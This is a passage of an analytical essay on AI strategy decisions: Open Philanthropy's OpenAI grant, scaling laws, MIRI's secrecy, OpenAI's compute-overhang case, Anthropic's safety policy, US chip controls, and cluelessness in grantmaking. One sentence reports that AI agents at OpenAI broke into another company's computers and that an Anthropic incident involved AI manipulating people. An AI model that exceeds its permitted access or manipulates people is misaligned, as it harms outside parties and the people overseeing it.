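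Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of the foundation's grants, later defended the OpenAI grant in an online discussion. He thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant, but that it would most likely have run short of money earlier and set up its for-profit company sooner. He hoped that the foundation's involvement had slowed things down.

One critic replied that OpenAI's survival was the wrong test, because research is unpredictable and money buys more attempts. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract huge investments, a laboratory with $100 million has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and a laboratory with $130 million has a 73 per cent chance. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy because investors also respond to a good story and smaller achievements, so OpenAI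 could have raised the missing money elsewhere. If he is right, the money itself did little good or harm, and the grant's value depends almost entirely on the board seat.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the seat achieved. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Another participant in the discussion recalled Cotra saying that the seat had led to improvements she couldn't describe for legal reasons, and that she didn't consider the grant a mistake. Both favourable judgments come from people connected with the funder, and Cotra's is reported second-hand.

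Karnofsky gave up his seat on OpenAI's board after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to launch Anthropic, a competitor. He endorsed Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, as his replacement. In November 2023 the board, including Toner, dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days. Toner and all but one of the other directors who had removed him left the board, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* recounts. The foundation had paid for influence over a very important company, and that influence failed when the board tried to use its strongest power.

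The grant could have been a good bet even if it turned out badly. The foundation had said publicly that it was willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and it was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. The weakness was in how the foundation checked its decision. Its advisers, OpenAI's staff and its director's household overlapped, and its published questions for reviewing the grant were whether OpenAI was a positive force and whether the partnership had changed anything. A funder worried about doing harm instead of good would also have written down what evidence would show that the grant was making AI more dangerous.

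### The scale of the funding since then

At the end of 2016 Karnofsky guessed that a cause such as AI risk could make good use of tens of millions of dollars a year. He left the foundation in April 2024, and it was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The only public figure for its total spending on AI safety is a rough one from Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. That figure is at least $336 million, about 12 per cent of all the foundation's grants, with about $50 million spent in 2024 alone. It is probably out of date and too low, but it is still more than ten times the OpenAI grant, which in 2017 was far larger than everything else the foundation had spent on AI risk by then.

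## AI strategy decisions that rested on one argument

Open Philanthropy had several reasons for making AI a priority, but some other major decisions about AI relied more heavily on one chain of reasoning. The decision-makers often published their arguments, so outsiders can check which steps turned out to be true.

Five well-known decisions can't be used to estimate a success rate for sequence thinking. They are not a random sample, and people tend to remember decisions that went unusually well or badly. In most cases nobody knows what would have happened otherwise, and the people involved often had other reasons, such as profit, that they left out of their published arguments. Acting on an argument whose steps are all true can also cause harm, so checking the steps doesn't show whether the decision did good overall.

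### The bet on scaling

In March 2019, when its best language model struggled to stay coherent for more than a page, OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing. Its researchers published the main technical evidence the following January, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Four of the paper's ten authors, including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic and made the same bet there. Their argument had roughly five steps:

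1. The most impressive AI systems have been the ones that used the most computing power.
2. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls at a steady rate as developers add computing power, data and size.
3. This will continue far beyond the largest models anyone has trained so far.
4. Models with a lower loss will have broader and more useful abilities.
5. A company should therefore spend heavily on larger models before anyone knows what they will be able to do.

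The evidence that more computing power lowers loss was strong. In the paper's experiments, ten times as much computing power, used efficiently, cut the loss by about 11 per cent. But the decision depended most on the claim that lower loss brings useful abilities, because customers don't pay for a lower loss. That claim had less support, since the paper didn't show which abilities a lower loss would bring.

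Many experts doubted OpenAI's bet on scaling. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of language researchers that year, only 17 per cent agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. OpenAI's bet didn't depend on a claim that strong, but the result shows that its confidence was unusual.

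Outside views conflicted, so a cluster thinker could reasonably have backed either side. Earlier waves of enthusiasm about AI had ended in disappointment. But in 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods which exploit more computing power had usually proved most effective in the end. OpenAI also didn't have to risk everything at once, since each model gave it some evidence about whether the next one was worth paying for.

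The next models justified the bet. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times the size of its predecessor and could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. By 2025, AI agents were completing software tasks that take people hours.

Computing power explains part of the recent growth in models' capabilities, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated it. Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That limit is still about 300 times the number of operations OpenAI used for GPT-3. Because the statement covers only "most" of the models, it is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's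 Shortform*.

Kaplan's figures also show that lower loss does not always mean greater ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test settings, so small gaps mean little. Larger gaps reflect reinforcement learning, which developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, driven by models trained to reason at length before answering.

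Lower loss brought useful abilities, but developers also found another way to get them that the 2020 argument didn't mention. Doubters who thought larger text-prediction models wouldn't be enough had a point, but those who expected progress to stall were wrong.

It is hard to say how much scale contributed, because some algorithms help much only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that trained only small models would have little reason to adopt it. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in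 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at the same progress in machine learning and concluded that the field was heading for disaster. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains why it would look for different foundations and keep most of its results to itself. The main steps were:

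1. Developers may soon build AI that is smarter than people, using methods that nobody understands well.
2. Nobody can reliably give such a system the right goals, because even experts are confused about basic ideas such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal.
3. MIRI is good at clearing up this kind of confusion, and has found new lines of research that engineers can help with.
4. It can clear up enough of the confusion before somebody builds the dangerous system.
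5. It will work faster in private, and privacy will also keep its insights from speeding up dangerous AI.

The argument depended most on its fourth step. Good theory would be of little use if it came too late, and MIRI could not predict how long the research would take. Its director, Nate Soares, thought success in time was "very possible" and wrote that none of his colleagues expected the research to die out soon.

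Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. It was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some colleagues still hoped to rescue parts of it, and MIRI's older theoretical research continued.

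The secrecy makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. MIRI had seen researchers think more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry that an idea might help somebody build dangerous AI. But outsiders couldn't find flaws in new work they never saw. MIRI had listed this loss of feedback among the policy's drawbacks, along with greater difficulty in recruiting, raising money and helping other researchers. It expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought faster progress would outweigh them.

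The possibility that little time remained before powerful AI was one of MIRI's main reasons for concentrating on research, but it also weakened the case for secrecy. If powerful AI was very close, MIRI observed, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence how people built more capable systems, so publishing them would be less dangerous. MIRI was unsure about the timing, though, and didn't want a policy that was safe only if AI came soon.

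Other perspectives gave more reason to doubt that the research would succeed than to doubt that secrecy was wise. MIRI guessed that most outsiders would see the work as only of academic interest, and admitted that concrete demonstrations supported it only weakly. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that the organization did too little to test its own abilities. But experts had ignored the risk itself without good reason, so their lack of interest in MIRI's solution was weak evidence against it.

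In 2018, MIRI said that enough people were already doing outreach and that its own strength was research. In a later strategy update, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and the public had reacted more sensibly to warnings about extinction than they predicted. They now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. They thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan they knew of.

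One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was still what MIRI did best, and that regulators and AI companies needed technical arguments and safety standards more than the public needed philosophical ones.

The new strategy has at least reached more people, though governments have not agreed to a halt. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) noted in their anniversary post, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, that a congressman had held the book up in the US Congress. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that the organisation raised about $3.4 million, which was 56 per cent of its target but still its best fundraising result ever.

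MIRI's written argument had one of the advantages that defenders of sequence thinking claim for that method. The research had to succeed by a deadline, and when Soares and Yudkowsky stopped believing it would, they said so publicly and moved on instead of quietly redefining success, as many organizations would have.

### Building early to avoid a sudden jump

OpenAI shared MIRI's fear of a sudden leap in AI's abilities but thought that building powerful AI sooner might prevent one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman published in February 2023, described early AI followed by slow improvement as the combination that "many of us" thought safest. With the missing links filled in, the argument was:

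1. A gradual change is safer than a sudden one, because society can adapt and researchers can learn from working with real systems.
2. If developers wait, the world will accumulate computing power that nobody is using for advanced AI. This is called a compute overhang.
3. Whoever then discovers how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could use the overhang to improve it very quickly.
4. Building AGI sooner leaves less of an overhang, and probably also makes it easier for developers to coordinate.
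5. Early development is therefore safer than delay, as long as improvement is slow afterwards.

OpenAI mentioned the overhang briefly. In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a commenter explained the idea using the example of a ten-year pause, during which chips might improve so much that AGI could then run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

The whole case for hurrying depends on chips improving and accumulating at much the same rate whether or not anyone is building advanced AI. But manufacturers make more AI chips when AI companies order more. If early success attracts money for computing, building early can create the chip surplus it was supposed to prevent.

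OpenAI itself then helped expand the supply of AI chips. Altman sought money to manufacture far more of them, and commenters asked why someone worried about an overhang would do that. A later commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion.

Chips in use can still be an overhang, because a company can move them from one job to another. This answers a reply Altman could make, that no idle stock is waiting for a breakthrough if companies run every new chip at full capacity. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. That is 1.4 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Most of the rest pays for experiments, serving customers and other work, and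 a company that discovered a much better training method could redirect a lot of it within weeks.

One commenter noticed this problem in 2023, arguing that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies will still have plenty of room to increase their computing power, which looks like a large overhang rather than a small one. So the step about unused computing power hasn't held, at least in the simple form OpenAI gave it.

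The claim about coordination has held up little better. Another commenter thought ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and that OpenAI had therefore brought powerful AI closer while making cooperation harder. OpenAI did delay GPT-4's release partly to avoid speeding up its competitors. In 2023 it also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit growth in the computing power used to create new models. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on loss instead. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures and explaining the drawbacks of using loss. More than three and a half years after OpenAI made its argument, leading scientists at the two companies were still discussing what to measure.

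The gradual transition has gone better so far. People have had several years to get used to increasingly capable systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that AI agents were helping OpenAI's researchers run a record number of experiments each, but that people still set the research priorities. People had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours. This doesn't show that building early made progress smoother, since nobody can observe what would have happened with a later start.

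The most dangerous part may also still be ahead. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training AI that can readily do a fifth of cognitive work. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. Developers would cross that gap in four years if it grew tenfold a year, or in two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. More data centres and faster algorithmic progress both shorten the transition that OpenAI wanted to be slow.

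Perspectives available in 2023 favored more caution. Several commenters suspected that Altman had decided to go ahead before he found the argument, and the argument suited a company that sold AI. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the plan to an oil company's promise to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A funder or regulator had good reason to ask for evidence about the supply of chips before relying on such a convenient argument.

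### A safety-minded company at the frontier

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a competitor that they hoped would be more careful. They gave their reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), and later that year Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the precautions it would take as its models became more capable. Together with the company's later statements, these documents make an argument like this:

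1. Powerful AI is probably coming soon, whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. Some of the most serious safety problems will appear only in highly capable models, so safety researchers need access to them.
3. Building those models is very expensive, so a safety-minded developer has to be commercially successful.
4. With a careful company among the leaders, competitors and governments will take more precautions.
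5. The company will hold back when going further would be too dangerous.

*Core Views* acknowledged that safety research might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but warned that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying outdated systems. The promise to hold back mattered most, because without it a safety-minded company might behave much like any other when the risks were greatest. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic made the promise somewhat more concrete by saying it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

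The claim that researchers need capable models has held up fairly well. In 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, a similar incident involving Anthropic's AI included manipulating people. Researchers couldn't have observed such behaviour in the models of 2020. But they need only access to advanced models, not ownership of the company that makes them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it will give outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Supporters of the argument can answer that outsiders get this access only when a company agrees.

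There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety framework also influenced competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. But the British government had also been asking AI companies for such policies, so Anthropic wasn't solely responsible.

The weakest part of Anthropic's original argument was its promise to hold back, and in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The change exposed a conflict between two steps of the argument, because a company that stops alone may lose the leading position that was supposed to make it useful. Anthropic could still choose to pause, though its staff may judge that stopping alone would achieve nothing. But outsiders can no longer rely on the commitment it made in 2023.

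Since then, Anthropic has put more emphasis on restraint by everyone. Amodei has called for slowing frontier development, and Anthropic expects its own measurements to change if companies coordinate to do this. International Business Times' *AI Developers Are Asking for Someone to Stop Them* (2026) describes scientists and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI asking institutions to impose limits that companies may be unwilling to impose on themselves. The request is sensible if a company that held back alone would lose too much to its competitors, but the people making it are conceding that a careful company at the frontier isn't enough.

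EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers one week in July, when safety work used an estimated 6 per cent of AI research compute and research and development led by AI used about 12 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about Anthropic's priorities, because some safety research needs little computing power and nobody has established what the right share would be.

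In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers cited the February change. They reported in their newsletter that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development. A cluster thinker should give some weight to agreement between people who want opposite things from AI policy, but shouldn't treat the signatures as 1,000 separate judgments, since everyone signed the same text and many had probably relied on the same news.

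OpenAI's founders had also wanted a safer alternative to existing AI companies, but when Anthropic was founded in 2021, OpenAI had already taken on a large investor and begun selling access to its models. Anyone who asked how similar projects had turned out would have expected commercial pressure to weaken Anthropic's promises. Anthropic's founders knew this history unusually well and could argue that they had learned from it. A single earlier case doesn't prove much, but it was a reason to want commitments that the company couldn't drop by itself.

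### Controls on chips

Governments can impose restraint on companies that won't accept it voluntarily, and in October 2022 the US government tried to impose it on another country. The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The two documents support an argument along these lines:

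1. Advanced AI would strengthen China's armed forces and its surveillance of its own people.
2. Developing such AI takes large numbers of advanced chips.
3. American companies and their allies control the designs, software and machines needed to make those chips.
4. China can't soon produce enough good chips itself or obtain them in some other way.
5. Restricting sales will therefore keep the United States well ahead.

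The argument depended most on its fourth step, although officials said little about it. There was some reason to doubt this step. After the United States tightened controls on satellite technology in 1999, European manufacturers began to offer satellites without American parts, and American companies lost sales. Chip companies made a similar complaint about the 2022 rules, though they had an obvious interest in opposing them. However, advanced chips are unusually hard to copy, which supports the case for the controls. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

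Four years later, China still has far less computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

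The gap is narrowing in some uses. DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Handling live traffic means running a finished model, which is easier on weaker chips than training a new one. So the claim that China couldn't soon replace American chips has mostly held, but it only ever applied to a limited period.

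The controls were only one of the causes. China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, and the American rules kept changing. Nvidia at first sold China slightly slower chips that complied with the rules, but the Commerce Department banned those a year later. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without restrictions, or how much less they would have invested in Huawei's.

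The step that has weakened most is the assumption that advanced AI needs more computing power than a country in China's position can assemble. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, although the gap in hardware is much larger. Kaplan's figures help explain this. If the largest data centre could train a model in a week, one with 7 per cent of its capacity would need about 14 weeks, a delay that a determined company could accept.

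backslashN drew a similar lesson for proposed international agreements, many of which rely on inspectors being able to find every cluster large enough to train dangerous AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold one-tenth as high.

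Less computing power is a bigger handicap in research, where companies run thousands of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the rate of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In that model, a company with as much research labour as its rival but 7 per cent of the computing power would progress at about 30 per cent of the rival's speed. The model leaves out copying published methods, which could make up some of the difference. The controls may therefore do more to slow the discovery of new methods in China, and to limit how many AI agents its companies can run, than to stop them from training a capable model.

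## Whether weighing many perspectives catches sign errors

Real decisions about AI strategy are a poor test of whether cluster thinking or sequence thinking is better at catching harmful plans, because usually nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. A hypothetical grant makes the two methods easier to compare. Suppose a leading AI company asks a foundation to fund its safety research. The research might make dangerous models easier to control, but it might also speed up their development.

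### One grant, judged by every method

The foundation scores the grant in points. One point equals the good a small vaccination grant does, and a negative score means more harm than good. A causal model of the research and its effects gives +100, with a likely error of 60 points either way. The record of similar grants gives −10 and expert opinion gives −5, each with a likely error of 20.

| Method | Result | Decision |
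|---|---|---|
| Follow the causal model | +100 | Fund |
| Average the three perspectives equally | +28 | Fund |
| Shrink the model's estimate towards a prior of 0 with a spread of 20 | +10 | Fund |
| Weight each perspective by its reliability | −1.8 | Decline |
| The same, but count the record and the experts as one perspective | +3.3 | Fund |
| Give each perspective one vote | 1 for, 2 against | Decline |
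| Give each perspective its own budget | The model's supporters pay for a smaller grant | Fund in part |

Karnofsky's formula for combining models gives each outside view nine times the causal model's weight because the outside view's error is a third as large. The weighted average is (100 − 90 − 45) ÷ 19, or about −1.8. A cluster thinker who instead caps the causal model's contribution would decline the grant if the cap were below 15 points, because the two outside views together count 15 points against it.

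Shrinking the model's estimate towards zero leaves a tenth of it here and, like any other discount, doesn't change its sign. A prior with a mean below zero can change the sign, but the foundation needs evidence for such a prior, and that evidence is another perspective. If it uses the record of similar grants as its prior, the estimate falls to +1. If it uses expert opinion instead, the estimate is +5.5. The estimate falls below zero only when the foundation counts both.

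The result therefore depends heavily on whether the experts' opinion and the track record are separate evidence. The experts may have based their opinion on the same few grants that make up the record. If so, the foundation should treat the two as a single perspective at about −7.5, and the average becomes +3.3. Partly shared errors are enough, because the average turns positive once the correlation between them passes 0.35. Spiro's study of language models cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and the correlation could easily be higher among experts who have all read the same evaluations.

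The verdict is just as sensitive to the causal model's error. If that error is 50 points instead of 60, the average with three separate perspectives is +0.5, and nobody can estimate such a model's error that precisely.

Neither −1.8 nor +3.3 gives much confidence about whether the grant is harmful or beneficial. If the errors follow bell curves, −1.8 means about a 55 per cent chance that it is harmful, and +3.3 means about a 57 per cent chance that it is beneficial. The foundation has learned more about the size of the effect than about its sign, since most of the +100 was probably error.

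That is still useful, because a foundation can usually spend the money on something else. If it can buy vaccinations that are reliably worth +5, they beat the AI grant whether or not the outside views are independent. The foundation then avoids a possibly harmful grant without having to settle whether it is harmful. The equal-weight average would lead it to fund the grant, because one unreliable figure of 100 dominates the result. Shrinkage towards zero would also lead it to fund the grant.

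### Voting on the sign

A cruder form of cluster thinking is to ignore the sizes and count how many perspectives suggest that the grant helps and how many suggest that it harms. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, worked out when a majority is right more often than its individual members. If five independent perspectives are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. If each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right 41 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only as often as a single perspective.

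If perspectives share some of their errors, the gain falls in between. When the five perspectives all copy the same source half the time and are otherwise independent, accuracy rises only from 60 per cent to about 64. The gain is even smaller when each perspective is barely better than a coin toss, as Karnofsky guessed people are about projects meant to improve the very long-run future. If each is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority of five independent perspectives is right 52 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 is right only 58 per cent of the time.

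An adviser can also have a good overall score without detecting any harmful grants. If 60 per cent of the grants that reach the foundation are beneficial, an adviser who approves everything is right 60 per cent of the time and never catches a harmful one. If five advisers all do this, their consensus may look impressive, but it provides no evidence that a grant is beneficial. Harmful proposals that reach a funder are also likely to look good, because applicants rarely submit proposals that look bad even to them.

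### Which perspectives can detect harm

A more useful question is how differently an adviser would have reacted if the grant were harmful. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of beneficial grants and 80 per cent of harmful ones. If the foundation starts with even odds, her approval raises the chance that the grant is beneficial to only 53 per cent, but her objection lowers it to 33 per cent. An objection from someone who rarely objects is much stronger evidence than her approval, and counting each as one vote ignores the difference.

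The record of AI safety grants is short and hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI is the obvious precedent for this one, and people still disagree about whether it did harm. A foundation can count the papers its past grants produced, but that only shows whether researchers did what they promised. Unless somebody also recorded the grants' effects on investment, product releases and regulation, the record contains little information about harm.

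Expert opinion has a different weakness. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work or used to work for the companies that build them, and they often trained together. They may know whether a technique works and still share the assumption that the world is safer with their own company in the lead. Agreement among ten of them may therefore not give the foundation ten independent pieces of evidence about that assumption. Outsiders are less likely to share it, but they often know less about the technology.

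The foundation can get more out of both groups by asking narrower questions. Engineers at the company can say whether the research would make its products easier to sell. A former employee or a competitor may be a better judge of whether the company would have paid for the work anyway, in which case the grant just frees the company's money for something else. It also helps to ask every adviser how the grant could do harm before asking whether to approve it, because an adviser who gives only an overall verdict may leave out a worry that seemed too minor to mention.

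### When a weight limit silences the warning

Sometimes the only perspective that points to the harm is speculative. Imagine the grant is worth +5 from each of four well-supported perspectives. One researcher argues that the new technique would reassure the company enough to release powerful agents it would otherwise have held back, and she puts the harm at −1,000. Nobody can confirm or refute her argument, so the foundation's weight limit counts it as only −10. The total is +10, and the foundation funds the research.

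If her argument has a 5 per cent chance of being right, the expected harm is 50 points and the foundation has made a bad mistake. It should decline whenever the chance is above 2 per cent. This is the same problem as in Beckstead's imagined nuclear meltdown, except that there may be no engineer who can settle it.

In his GiveWell post, Karnofsky observes that a group deciding by consensus tends to dismiss anyone who claims that one part of the picture matters vastly more than the others think. He counts this in favour of cluster thinking, because such claims are usually mistaken. But a warning about a rare disaster is a claim of the same kind. Voting is no safer than consensus. If the researcher is right about such effects 90 per cent of the time, and five others who disagree with her are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, they would outvote her even though she is slightly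 more likely to be right.

If the foundation limited the weight it gives to speculative benefits but not to speculative harms, it would reject almost every grant, since somebody can imagine a catastrophe following from nearly any of them. The rule also wouldn't clearly settle this case, because refusing the money might lead the company to close its safety team.

A better response is to treat a warning that hits the limit as a reason to investigate before paying. Karnofsky advises people who want to persuade a cluster thinker to make their argument less uncertain. That is reasonable advice for someone asking for money, but less so for someone raising an alarm, who may have no budget to investigate, so the foundation should do that work itself. A few weeks of interviews about how the company decides on releases might move the researcher's 5 per cent far in either direction.

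### Effects that nobody can foresee

All of this assumes that the foundation's perspectives contain some information about the effects that matter most. Karnofsky relies on outside views for this information, even about effects nobody has listed, but philosophers who write about cluelessness doubt that anyone can predict those effects.

Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) discusses someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both of them get home a little later, they delay other people by a few seconds, and some of those people conceive different children as a result. Everything those children and their descendants do depends partly on that act. Greaves argues that such effects neither fade over time nor cancel out, though some philosophers have hoped they would. The number of altered lives grows with each generation, and the sum of random gains and losses tends to move away from zero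 as they accumulate. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping will turn out better than walking on.

Greaves doesn't think this should worry people who decide by expected value. For every story in which helping leads to an extra dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does, so the two cancel in expectation. This argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities the same probability if they have no more evidence for one than for the other.

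Applying the principle everywhere leads to contradictions. A book of unknown colour has a 50 per cent chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a 10 per cent chance if the options are ten colours. Greaves thinks some restricted version must be right, because medical statistics depends on similar reasoning, and she thinks it clearly applies to the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between easy and hard cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

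In the hard cases, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, someone has reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one action would tend to be much better than those of another, different reasons to think they would tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh the two sets of reasons. Her example is giving away bed nets. Saving children changes the size of the population for decades, and the arguments that the world has too many people are quite unlike the arguments that it has too few. Health care from foreign donors might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

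The AI grant fits this description well. Better safety research might keep a relatively careful company in the lead, or it might help the company persuade legislators that they don't need to act. One argument is about competition and the other about politics, and the foundation has no common measure for judging how much of one would offset the other.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities for each outcome, because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. Say the grant is worth +60 under some of the probabilities the foundation considers reasonable and −40 under others, while declining is worth 0. A permissive rule called maximality allows any action unless some alternative is better under all of those probabilities, so the foundation may either fund or decline. A stricter rule forbids both, since each looks worse than the other under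 some probabilities. On a third version of the idea, it is indeterminate which choice is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

This differs from thinking the options equally good. If they were equal, one extra point in favour of the grant would decide the matter. Adding a point to a range of −40 to +60 gives −39 to +61, which still includes zero and so doesn't decide it. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that, given the importance of indirect effects, many of effective altruists' rankings of causes are in tension with the maximality rule.

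Greaves isn't sure how serious the problem is. People face equally complicated reasons on each side when they choose a degree, take a job or decide whether to have children, and most of them aren't paralysed. She suggests that donors who feel paralysed may be overreacting, or that her account of complex cluelessness may have missed what troubles them. She also allows that the orthodox answer may be correct, in which case people should settle on one probability and act on it.

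### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also called *Cluelessness*, draws the much stronger conclusion that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. He argues that such a preference requires some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could take every possible consequence into account, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. In his view, nobody has such a reason, because everyone's picture of the consequences for all beings everywhere is too coarse, partly because people haven't thought of some of the possibilities. He doesn't conclude that nothing matters, since his argument leaves other values, such as honesty and compassion, in place.

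If he is right, adding more perspectives won't solve the foundation's problem. Suppose the effects it hasn't thought of could add or subtract 200 points, and no evidence narrows that range. The causal model's +100 could then be anything from −100 to +300, and the weighted average of −1.8 anything from about −202 to +198. Another perspective helps only if it contains information about the missing effects. DiGiovanni asks why a rule of thumb should track consequences on so large a scale, since whatever made it work in the past may mislead in unfamiliar conditions.

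DiGiovanni rejects the common reply that people can ignore unknown effects because they are as likely to be good as bad. He argues that each newly discovered possibility should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, which makes an exact balance implausible. Robi Rahman, commenting on the post, thought this was good news, because people with information about which way their estimates are biased should correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that the information points in several directions and that its overall direction is ambiguous. He may be right, but his answer depends on a judgment that the evidence is too confusing for even a rough guess, which his critics deny.

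Some of those critics point to forecasting. Gregory Lewis argues that people beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar guesses about which actions do good should also be better than nothing. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but thinks nobody knows how to weigh it against opposing considerations. Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen possibilities, and people aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that ignorance becomes decisive only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland* replies that it is unclear which comparisons meet that condition, and that people can justify a choice in at least some contrived cases.

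This reply matters for the AI grant because people have some evidence about whether the research would attract investment or delay a law, which depends on what companies and politicians do over the next few years. DiGiovanni's questions are much closer to whether the resulting civilization would be good for every being it ever affects. A foundation that mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next decade has less reason to think itself clueless than one that wants to improve the whole future.

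A competition tied to the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* in August 2026 received 76 essays. According to *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, the judges awarded several prizes but withheld one of up to $50,000, and they had not significantly changed their minds. Two of the three judges, Mogensen and DiGiovanni, had published arguments for cluelessness, so the result is weak evidence that the replies fail.

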